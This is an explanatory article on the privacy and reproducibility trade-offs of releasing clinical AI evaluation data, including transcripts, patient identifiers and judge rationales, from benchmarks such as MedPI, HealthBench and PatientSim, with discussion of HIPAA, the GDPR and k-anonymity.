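# Publishing conversation data from medical AI evaluations: patient identifiers, judge rationales and reproducibility

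## What a clinical AI evaluation produces

A clinical AI evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence system handles medical work, such as answering a patient's questions or suggesting a treatment. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have learned from a very large body of text to reply to what a user types. Early evaluations gave these models multiple-choice questions from medical exams. These tests have become much less useful. Ethan Goh, who runs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, notes in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models now score close to 100% on them.

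Exam questions also leave out most of a consultation. Patients rarely present the relevant facts in a neat paragraph, so a doctor has to ask for them. Medical schools have long tested this skill with standardized patients, trained actors who play a patient from a written case while examiners score the student. Actors and examiners are too expensive to bring in every time a developer changes a model. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one language model to play the patient, one to play the doctor, and others to grade the result. The company Lumos published this benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) in January 2026, along with much of the underlying data.

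### From health record to score

Each MedPI conversation begins with a task that pairs a reason for the visit with an objective. There are nine reasons, including asthma, depression, lupus and seizure disorder, and five objectives: a diagnosis, lifestyle advice, screening, medication advice or treatment advice. Fajardo and colleagues used 34 of the 45 possible pairs. Patients are spread unevenly across the reasons, with 60 each for anxiety and depression and six for pregnancy.

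Every patient in MedPI has an invented health record, called a patient packet. MedPI generated the packets with a modified version of Synthea, a program that produces artificial medical histories. A packet holds demographic details, diagnoses over time, medications, allergies, laboratory results, vital signs and major clinical events, but no doctors' notes or scans. A synthetic patient is one who exists only as a constructed record and whom a model or a person plays in conversation. The source record is the record from which someone built that patient. MedPI's source records are invented, whereas PatientSim, another patient simulator, draws on real hospital records.

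MedPI's software converts the events in a packet into memories that the simulated patient draws on in conversation. Each memory has an importance rating, timestamps and a score for each of 27 emotions. After every message from the doctor, a separate language model re-estimates how the patient feels. That estimate affects which memories come up next and what the patient withholds.

The model under test plays the doctor. It has only a short set of instructions, the patient's full name and the reason for the visit, and it cannot see the packet or search the web. It opens the conversation, which runs until either side ends it or the two have exchanged 50 messages in total. The median length is 13 messages, and 56 of the 7,097 conversations reached the limit.

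In one partly published conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the doctor, and the patient, Eleanor Rutherford, wants treatment advice for a seizure disorder. By the sixth message she has described a metallic taste before each seizure, a rise from one or two seizures a month to four or five, a daughter who is usually on the phone when they happen, and a wish to stay independent and keep working. The transcript is the full text of all 18 messages, in order, with the speakers marked.

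Language models called judges score each transcript against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. MedPI uses judges from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which write a short discussion of the conversation before scoring it. Text that a judge writes to explain or prepare a score is called a rationale, and its form varies between benchmarks. In the Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns a true-or-false decision with a short rationale for each of 30 criteria per case.

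MedPI's rubric has 105 dimensions, such as empathy, dosing accuracy and how clearly the doctor explains the limits of a test. The judge scores each applicable dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary), with no neutral midpoint. In MedPI's catalogue, 46 dimensions apply to every conversation and each of the other 59 applies to only one objective, so a treatment-advice conversation like Eleanor Rutherford's should get 57 scores. The whole benchmark produces roughly 400,000 scores.

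Nine models played the doctor, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each was meant to see each of the 366 patients up to three times, for a maximum of 9,882 conversations. The evaluation produced 7,097, with between 830 and 837 from each of eight models and 421 from MedGemma, Google's medical model. Fajardo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to generation errors and other operational problems, but do not identify which conversations failed.

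### The files MedPI released

The authors list these items as public, in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data:

- all 7,097 transcripts, with speaker turns
- CSV files (plain tables), per conversation and per patient, containing synthetic patient identifiers, the reason for the visit and its objective, high-level demographic variables, scores for each dimension and category, judge rationales and basic model metadata
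- the catalogue of 105 dimensions, with a name, category and short description for each

The patient identifier is the code that links one patient's transcripts, scores and rationales across the files. Each patient appears in about 19 conversations on average, and the identifier lets an outsider group them and compare how different models handled the same patient.

The list includes neither the patient packets nor the code that turns a packet into a simulated patient. Only some of the prompts (the written instructions given to each model) are public. Fajardo and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the judges' prompts, but the only prompts it contains are the doctor's and the one for estimating the patient's emotions.

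The listed files are still enough to resolve some discrepancies. The paper's summary table gives a range of 11 to 14 turns for the middle 60% of conversations, while its appendix gives roughly 12 to 17 messages for the middle 50%. Both give a median of 13, so turns and messages appear to be the same unit. If so, the two ranges cannot both be right, because the middle 60% has to contain the middle 50%. Anyone with the transcripts can resolve this by counting. The files can also resolve the differences between the paper, which reports 7,097 conversations and 29 categories, and Lumos AI's *MedPI Eval*, a white paper on the same benchmark that reports 7,010 conversations and 31 competencies.

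A third discrepancy is harder to resolve. Lumos AI advertises scoring "calibrated against human raters", but Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody knows how closely the judges agree with medical experts on all 105 dimensions. Resolving this would require human scores rather than counting, and the release list includes no human scores.

### Reanalysis, rescoring and rerunning

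Whether an outsider can reproduce an evaluation depends on which part they want to redo. Reanalysis means recomputing results from the published scores. Rescoring means applying a new judge, human or machine, to the published transcripts. Rerunning means producing new conversations with the same patients and procedure.

| Level | Files it needs | What MedPI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Scores per conversation, with patient identifier, model and task; names of the dimensions | All of these |
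| Rescoring | Transcripts and rubric; to repeat the original judging, also the judge's prompts, version and settings | Transcripts and short descriptions of the dimensions; no judge prompts |
| Rerunning | Patient records, simulator code and prompts, the doctor's prompt, the same model versions | The doctor's prompt and one simulator prompt; no records or code |

The public files of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, include 60,896 individual judgments in which physicians marked whether a model's response met a given criterion. The 186 physicians are identified by anonymous codes. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed these judgments to study why physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because each physician keeps the same code across cases, they could separate the effect of lenient graders from that of contentious cases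 or criteria, which averages alone would not have allowed. The physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the criterion for 15.8%. Most of the remaining 81.8% seems to come from the particular case.

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagree less when they grade within their own specialty, but had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. They found no effect but considered the proxy too weak to rule one out. A column with the true specialty would have allowed a better test, but it would also have made the physicians easier to identify.

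When a model assigns the scores, reanalysis benefits from the judge's raw output as well as the final score. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judge models, promises to release about 541,000 judgments, each with the verdict, the judge's reasoning and the raw response. Other researchers could then recompute any reported figure or apply their own metrics.

Rescoring requires a detailed rubric as well as the transcripts. A new judge could start on MedPI's transcripts immediately and, like the original judges, would work from them without seeing the patient packet. The rubric is the weak point, because the public catalogue describes most dimensions in a single sentence ("clarity", for instance, is about whether the language is clear, concise and easy to understand) and does not explain what separates a 2 from a 3. Two judges could therefore disagree about a conversation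 only because they drew that line in different places.

Better documentation would remove some of this doubt. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for model judges, calls for the models, the final prompts and the scoring function, which turns a judge's output into a score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) provides a fuller package, with exact prompts, raw outputs from 170,890 judge calls, and a version and call date for every judge hosted by an outside company. The dates matter because companies change and retire the models they host.

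Rerunning is the most demanding level, and the only one that can test a new model on MedPI's patients. Even with every file, the new conversations would not match the old ones word for word, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. A rerun can still confirm the overall pattern. Without the packets and the simulator, an outsider would have to build new patients, which would make it a different test.

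### HealthBench: conversations without an ending

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 after working with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations, which, according to Fierce Healthcare, came from synthetic generation and human adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a user's question that the model under test must reply to, according to TechRound.

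A grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checks the reply against a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for misleading advice. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible. Fierce Healthcare and TechRound both report 48,562 criteria, while HealthDay (2025) reports more than 57,000.

A published MedPI transcript records what one of nine models did, while a published HealthBench conversation is an unfinished exchange that any later model can complete without a patient simulator. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that all the test data and evaluation methods are on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders can run the test on a new model without rebuilding anything. The drawback of this format is that the model writes only one reply.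 HealthBench can give a model credit for asking a good question, but it cannot show what the model would have done with the patient's answer.

The conversations are synthesized partly to protect privacy. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, told STAT News that the team wanted to balance the benefits of releasing the data against "the privacy constraints of using realistic data", in remarks reproduced by HealthDay. Synthesizing the conversations let OpenAI deal with much of the privacy problem in advance instead of relying on removing names and dates from real chats. Publishing the data does not by itself show whether synthesized conversations test the same things as real ones.

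HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and is also openly available. In each of its 525 cases, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians wrote a rubric for every case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and about a third of the examples come from doctors who were actively looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI later released another open benchmark, which its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as the work of more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

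Outside researchers have made use of this openness. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran 22 models on HealthBench Professional for *InclusionMed* (2026), its index of medical benchmarks. Each model answered every case eight times, producing 4,200 graded replies per model. The researchers had also tried the original HealthBench on eight models, but dropped it because its scores didn't distinguish the models well enough.

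### Checking, protecting and limiting misuse

Anyone planning a release like these wants to let others check the results, protect the people the data might describe, and limit misuse. These aims conflict over particular files, and often over particular columns, so a single decision to open or restrict a whole dataset is likely to be too coarse.

Anyone rescoring a transcript by the original criteria needs the rubric, but publishing it also lets developers train models on the criteria later used to grade them. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination, and it can raise a score without making the model any better at medicine. The InclusionMed Collaboration reviews candidate benchmarks for safeguards against contamination. Its index combines four public benchmarks with a private diagnostic test of 312 cases, so outsiders largely have to trust the scores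 on that test.

MedPI's demographic columns let readers see that 245 of the 366 patients are Asian, a skew the paper calls unrealistic, and test whether models serve some groups worse than others. But combined with a diagnosis and an age group, the same columns can single out one patient. That may do no harm if the record is wholly invented, but some benchmarks draw on real cases. The physicians who built ClinConsensus, for example, either wrote original scenarios or reworked de-identified real cases. How well a synthetic patient protects real ones therefore depends a great deal on the source record.

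## Where synthetic patients and their identifiers come from

The privacy risk of releasing synthetic patients depends on the records they are based on. The term "synthetic" covers both MedPI's invented patients and PatientSim's, whose details came from the charts of people who went to an emergency department. The sources a developer can use, in rough order of rising risk, are records that a program invents, cases that clinicians write, published case reports, the output of a model trained on patient records, and patient records themselves.

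### Patients invented by a program or a clinician

Synthea, the program behind MedPI's patients, builds medical histories from rules. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* that Synthea's timelines reflect how illness is distributed in a population, not the data of individual patients. A Synthea patient has asthma because the program gives asthma to a certain share of the people it creates. A real person may by coincidence have the same age, diagnosis and medication, but the rest of the record contains no facts about them.

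Fajardo and colleagues did not try to match MedPI's patients to the population of any country or health system. That limits what the benchmark can predict about a particular hospital's patients, but it does not weaken privacy.

Shawon and colleagues drew more directly on real records. Using data from 58,446 people with major depressive disorder in All of Us, a US national research program that collects health records, they calculated how common various diagnoses and treatments were and how strongly each was related to a patient's response to antidepressants. Their simulator assembles new patients from those statistics, and no simulated patient is a copy of a participant. The team has published its code and simulated conversations. The remaining risk lies in statistics about very small groups. If only one participant had a certain pair of diagnoses, a published figure for that pair would describe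 one person. Shawon and colleagues state that they followed All of Us's rules on publishing results.

Cases written by clinicians are less predictable than those generated by a program. A doctor who writes a case from scratch may still borrow from a real patient, including the unusual job or accident that made the patient memorable. A benchmark that mixes original cases with adapted real ones, as ClinConsensus does, should record which is which, because the adapted cases need to be checked for how much the physician changed.

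### Published case reports

In a case report, doctors describe a single patient in a medical journal. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used such reports to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat racial groups differently. They took 200 patients from PMC-Patients, a collection of 167,000 summaries of published cases. A language model extracted each patient's condition and history, deleted any mention of race, and inserted one of four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers call the results hypothetical patients, but the details other than race are those of a real person, and a literature search could lead back to the case report.

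The patients had consented to publication and the articles are public, so a benchmark built this way reveals little that a reader could not already find. But it can attach false details to a real case. For example, GPT-3.5 gave some of the Black male patients a safari trip in South Africa. Someone who traced such a report to its source would find a real patient whose travel history the model had made up.

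Yang and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that GPT-3.5 could reproduce the exact text of an original case report when given only the patient's information and condition. They suspected that older articles were in its training data, so they restricted the study to the most recent 6,681 articles, about 4% of the collection.

This evidence is limited. The team mentions the copying when explaining how it chose its data, doesn't report how often it happened, and was using a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The copied text was also already public. Still, it shows that a language model can reproduce a source word for word from a partial description, which would be a serious leak if the source were a private chart.

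Memorization also matters for simulators that start from invented records. A model playing a patient has to improvise whatever the record leaves out, and some of those details could come from a case report it has memorized. This risk seems minor for MedPI, since such a report would usually be public.

### Generators that learn from patient records

Some generators are trained on a large set of real records and produce new ones that resemble them. One common type, the generative adversarial network, trains one model to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. According to Shawon and colleagues, variants of this method produce more realistic data than rule-based programs do on benchmarks from MIMIC, a research database of de-identified hospital records. But a generator that fits its training data very closely may have memorized individual records, especially unusual ones.

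The most obvious privacy failure is a generated record that is nearly identical to a real one. Developers can check for this by comparing each generated record with its closest training record. A subtler failure is output that reveals whose records were in the training data. In a membership-inference test, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to determine whether the generator was trained on it, for instance by checking whether generated records cluster unusually closely around it.

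An attacker who already holds a person's record can still learn something sensitive by finding out that it was in a dataset. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 documents from 1,821 patients of a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. Anyone who could show that a person was in that dataset would know that the person had been a psychiatric patient.

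Frydman-Gani and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models on these documents to detect psychiatric symptoms. They say nobody can publicly release models fine-tuned on real records, because the models might leak patient data. To make a model they could share, they took short phrases that clinicians had marked in the notes, checked by hand that none contained identifying information, and had Llama 3 write new sentences around them. They then trained a model on 3,740 of these sentences. It scored 0.79 on a measure that penalizes both missed symptoms and false alarms, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the models trained on real notes.

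The privacy argument is that Llama 3 never saw the notes, so it could not repeat them. That is stronger than passing a membership-inference test, which shows only that a particular attack failed. However, short phrases are enough to teach a model to spot symptoms, whereas a simulated patient needs a complete, coherent medical history. A developer who trains a generator on complete records can't use the same argument, and should publish the results of both a search for copies and a membership-inference test. The GPT-3.5 observation can't replace those results, because it involved a different kind of model and includes no rate.

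### PatientSim and the admission number

In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) used real records directly, drawing on MIMIC's hospital data, emergency department data and free-text notes. They selected admissions with exactly one emergency department stay and a single diagnosis code for that stay. They excluded records with gaps in the demographic fields and patients whose records mentioned problems such as coma or slurred speech. From the rest, they sampled up to 40 records for each of five diagnoses (heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke), which gave them 170 profiles.

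Each profile has 24 items. Structured facts such as race and insurance came from the database tables, and details of lifestyle and symptoms came from the notes. The published fields include occupation, living situation, children, drug use, sexual history and illnesses in the family. Seven of the 170 patients are each the only patient in their racial or ethnic category.

Kyung and colleagues invented the patient's manner. They combined six personalities, three levels of English and two levels of memory for medical history into 36 personas, and added a highly confused patient as the 37th. A simulated patient who answers impatiently in basic English may therefore have the medical history of a real person who was calm and fluent. The model playing the patient also makes statements that the profile does not support, and clinicians rated a sample of these for plausibility. Anyone who identified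 the person behind a profile would find true and invented details mixed in the dialogue.

The release is extensive. It contains:

- all 170 profiles
- dialogues between the simulated patients and human doctors, with the doctors' ratings and comments
- dialogues with a model playing the doctor, for each of eight models playing the patient
- logs of the scores that a judge model gave
- the plausibility ratings, and a notebook for analyzing the results

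An admission number from MIMIC, called hadm_id, links the profiles, dialogues and plausibility ratings. It is also part of the code for each rated utterance, so deleting the hadm_id column before sharing the ratings would not remove the number.

Since MIMIC identifies admissions by the same number, anyone with access to both datasets can match a PatientSim dialogue to the original hospital record. Researchers can use the match to check whether a profile is faithful to the chart, but the number also links the dialogue to much more information than the 24 items in the profile. Kyung and colleagues do not explain how MIMIC assigns the number. Because MIMIC is de-identified, it is probably a substitute for the hospital's own number, but the records can be matched either way.

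A new random code for each patient would have avoided this. The table matching codes to admission numbers could have stayed in a separate file for those who needed it.

Kyung and colleagues describe PatientSim as a "privacy-compliant environment". That description is reasonable while the files are under credentialed access, which limits downloads to verified users who complete training and sign a data use agreement. It would no longer be reasonable if someone posted the files on a public website.

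Anyone can access MedPI's released files, and this openness is much easier to justify because the patient records are invented. However, PatientSim's approved users can access material of kinds that MedPI doesn't release to anyone, including patient profiles and human ratings. MedPI's patient packets don't describe real people, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. A better reason would be to keep test material out of future training data.

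### Random codes, derived codes and names in the text

The safest patient identifier is a random code. The developer generates one for each patient and, if anyone will need to trace it back, securely stores the table that matches codes to patients. Without that table, nobody can trace the code itself to a patient, but it still links all the files about one patient, so readers can combine details from them.

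Another option is to calculate the code from something in the source record. Developers often do this with a hash function, which turns any input into a string of characters that looks random. The result can be unsafe to publish even though nobody can feasibly run a good hash function backwards. If there are few enough possible inputs, an attacker can hash each one until the result matches the code.

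Suppose a developer hashes an eight-digit admission number. There are at most 10⁸, or 100 million, such numbers. An attacker who knows or guesses the hash function can hash every one and look for matches with the published codes. At ten million guesses a second, this takes

100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 seconds

and decodes every patient in the release, not just one. A longer hash would not help, because the number of possible inputs stays the same. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would stop the attack, but only while the key stays secret. A random code has no such weakness, because there is no formula against which to test a guess.

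The attack recovers an admission number, not a name, so the harm depends on whether the attacker has other files containing that number. A hospital employee could use it to look up the patient, but a stranger may be unable to do anything with it.

Identifiers can also appear in the conversation itself, where changing the code doesn't remove them. For example, MedPI's doctor model can greet the patient by name, which puts the name in the transcript. The names are invented, but with 366 patients, some probably match those of living people. A real person named Eleanor Rutherford could find her name attached to a seizure disorder she doesn't have. A clear notice in the dataset would help, but replacing names with a placeholder would help more.

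Invented phone numbers and addresses can also belong to real people. In *ASQ-PHI*, Weatherhead, Golovko and McCaffrey (2026) released 1,051 invented clinical search queries for testing software that removes identifying details. GPT-4o wrote all 2,973 identifiers in the queries, including names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and medical record numbers. Clinicians and other experts reviewed 300 records for medical plausibility and correct labeling, but the paper reports no check on whether any identifier belongs to a real person. A model asked for a realistic phone number could easily produce one that works. Developers can avoid this by using numbers reserved for fiction, such as 555-0100 to 555-0199 in the United States.

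ASQ-PHI lists the exact text of every identifier, so users can find and replace them all. Simulated consultations could come with the same kind of list.

In PatientSim, the real names came from the human doctors, who mentioned them during their conversations. Kyung and colleagues replaced these names with pseudonyms, so a reader cannot tell a pseudonym from a real name that the team missed. If they had used placeholders instead, any leftover name would stand out.

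### The two HIPAA tests

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, protects identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, health plans, clearinghouses and their contractors. It doesn't cover an invented record, because the record describes no real patient. A profile taken from a hospital chart is protected at first, and the hospital can treat it as de-identified only if it passes one of two tests. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains both tests.

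The first test, Safe Harbor, has two conditions. The first is that the hospital must remove 18 categories of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than the year. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so a daughter's name must go too. Ages over 89 must go into a single category of 90 or older. Seven PatientSim patients are in the 90 to 100 age group, so anyone applying this test to the profiles would need to check that none gives an exact age above 89.

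The last of the 18 categories is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. An exception allows a code that lets the hospital re-identify its own records, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how to reverse it. A random code can qualify, but a hashed admission number can't, however strong the hash, because it is derived from the patient's record. Publishing only part of an identifier also fails Safe Harbor. JD Supra's *OCR releases de-identification guidance* gives patient initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as examples.

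The other condition is that the hospital has no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or combined with other information, to identify the patient. This matters for conversations because a patient can reveal a great deal without giving any of the listed identifiers. If the hospital knows that a patient's story about an accident matches a well-known news report, removing the name and date is not enough.

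The second test, Expert Determination, has no fixed list. Someone with suitable statistical or scientific expertise must conclude that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying a patient is very small, and must document the analysis. The expert must consider other information that the recipient could reasonably obtain. Anyone could receive an open dataset, including a patient's neighbor or former colleague, while a restricted one goes to a smaller group of researchers. Transcripts that fail the test for open release could therefore still pass it for restricted release.

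HHS acknowledges that both tests leave some risk of identification. Once data passes either test, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use, so the hospital has little recourse if the assessment of an openly published file turns out to be wrong.

### Identifiability under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Invented patients fall outside it for the same reason they fall outside HIPAA. Profiles of real patients are harder to classify when they are pseudonymized, meaning that the recipient has only codes and someone else holds the table that matches codes to names.

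The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, dealt with this situation outside medicine. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments, pseudonymized, to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

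The Court held that pseudonymized data may not be personal data for a recipient if the pseudonymization actually prevents that recipient from identifying people. But the Court assessed the duty to inform people from the board's position when it collected their comments, so the board had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that gives coded profiles to a benchmark developer may have to inform its patients, even if the developer cannot identify them.

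The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, so the ruling affects people who grade AI systems as well as patients. PatientSim includes clinicians' ratings and written comments, with an identifier for each clinician. Only four clinicians took part in the human evaluation, so colleagues might be able to work out who wrote what. A benchmark can therefore contain personal data about its graders even if all its patients are invented.

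*EDPS v SRB* concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has since drawn on it for the GDPR. The board published draft guidelines on anonymization on July 7, 2026, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives October 30 as the end of the public consultation. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that in practice the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

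Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), this may be so when identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost or effort, or is against the law. A contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one. Users of releases like PatientSim sign an agreement, which may well make misuse less likely, but under the guidelines it would not be enough on its own to make the profiles anonymous.

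The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a narrower definition of personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The member states also opposed the new definition. The agreement announced on October 21 keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymization (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

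Earlier drafts indicate what those provisions might involve. A note from the Council of the EU describes a new article that would add to the body of the law a test now in its preamble, which asks whether anyone has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person. The article would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymization effectively prevents identification by others. A later Council of the EU (2026) draft added a paragraph on passing on pseudonymized data or making it available, as a benchmark developer does when publishing coded patient profiles.

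None of this was law when the member states agreed their position. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations on a final text could begin, so developers planning a release had to use the existing definition.

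## What transcripts show and whom they can identify

Privacy law limits what a developer can publish about real people, but the case for releasing transcripts also depends on what others can learn from them. A randomized trial led by the University of Oxford illustrates how much a score can leave out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios.

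Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

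### Where the advice got lost

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

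A reader can tell from these scores that something went wrong between the models and the people, but not whether the models failed to suggest the right condition or people ignored it. Bean and colleagues extracted every condition the models mentioned in the transcripts and found both problems. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. In many of these conversations, the person left it out of their final answer.

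Participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. One participant seems to have held back details on purpose, to test the chatbot's suggestions against them. The models made mistakes too. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

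Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each problem is, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the transcripts show specific problems that a developer could fix and that the scores alone would not reveal, such as a chatbot that doesn't ask about missing symptoms.

Using simulated patients avoids involving real people, but it didn't offer the same insight when Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in 300 conversations. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their results also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers found no relationship between simulated and real participants' scores for naming conditions. For the level of care, the simulated participants were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations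 of model and scenario.

These simulated participants had only a short prompt and no equivalent of the memories and emotions in MedPI, so a more elaborate simulator might do better. The result is still a reason not to assume that MedPI's transcripts contain the failures that occur with real patients. Transcripts of real people have value that simulated ones may lack, so a developer can't always avoid the privacy problem by simulating patients.

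### What others could do with HELPMed

Bean and colleagues released the trial's data as HELPMed, on GitHub and Hugging Face, along with the full text of the scenarios. The dataset has 1,800 conversations, 600 for each model.

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, used the trial's transcripts to study how well the chatbots communicated, which the trial had not scored. Two experts rated 12 conversations using an instrument adapted from one that medical schools use to assess applicants. The chatbots were generally polite, but they structured conversations poorly and rarely asked targeted questions. This fits the trial's finding that many opening messages were incomplete, since a good doctor would have asked for the missing information.

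In one conversation, the user asks twice whether they need to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replies that it could not find the information. In another, the chatbot sends an empty reply. One expert took a missing reply like this for a technical fault and the other considered it hostile, so they had to agree on a rule. Noticing and settling this disagreement required the text.

This is a small example of rescoring. Amelung and colleagues chose long conversations from only two scenarios, so their ratings don't describe the whole dataset, and some of the researchers had also worked on the trial. They selected conversations using labels for the model, the scenario and whether the participant had chosen the right level of care, so the transcripts would have been much less useful without those labels.

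The researchers removed participants' pseudonyms from the HELPMed data before publishing it. Unless another code replaced them, an outsider can't tell which two conversations came from the same person. That protects participants, because a reader can't combine what someone revealed in both. But it also makes it harder to tell whether a conversation went badly because the person struggles with chatbots or because the scenario is difficult for everyone. Borgohain and Mariathas could make a similar distinction in HealthBench, between lenient graders and contentious cases, by using the physicians' codes.

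### Counting the patients who match

A transcript without a name or code can still identify a patient if its details fit only one person. A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as age group or diagnosis, that identifies nobody alone but can do so in combination with others. Researchers usually measure this risk with k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney introduced in 2002. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records, so that each record matches at least k − 1 others on those details.

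Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients. Of these, 150 are in their sixties, 70 of those are men, and three of the men have lupus. A transcript that reveals all three details matches three patients, so k = 3. If the patient also mentions a drug that only one of the three takes, k falls to 1 and the transcript matches only that patient. Each further detail either lowers k or leaves it unchanged.

There is no single safe value. Privacy researchers often treat anything below 5 as risky. The US agency that runs Medicare bars anyone from publishing counts of 1 to 10 from its data, so the minimum is effectively 11.

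A team that includes the authors of ASQ-PHI measured how quickly k falls when someone describes a patient bit by bit. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, were concerned about doctors who ask a chatbot for advice and leave out the patient's name but keep adding clinical details. They used 133,262 records from Synthea, the program behind MedPI's patients, and drew 5,000 patients at random. For each one, they revealed up to 11 details in the order in which doctors usually present a case:

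- age by decade, gender, race, ethnicity and marital status
- main condition, second condition and main medication
- whether the patient had had any procedure, and whether they had any allergy
- the year of their first recorded visit

None of these is on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers. After each step, the researchers counted how many of the 133,262 records still matched.

The median k fell to about 13,700 after the age decade was added and reached single digits by the seventh or eighth step. By the end, 86.2% of patients had k below 11, 79.9% had k below 5, and 64.6% were unique (k = 1).

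Weatherhead and colleagues also varied the order in which details were revealed. Among patients whose k fell below 5, the drop took a median of seven steps in the usual clinical order, eight in a random order and four when the rarest details came first. These differences matter for a chatbot that might warn a doctor during a conversation, but much less for a published transcript, because readers get all the details at once and the final k is the same in any order.

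### When a small k matters

The study involved no actual conversations. The software revealed coded fields from a record. A real consultation may contain fewer of these fields, since patients have little reason to mention their ethnicity or the year of their first visit, but it may also contain much that the fields leave out. None of the 11 fields would include Eleanor Rutherford's metallic taste or her daughter on the phone, but someone who knew her might recognize both details.

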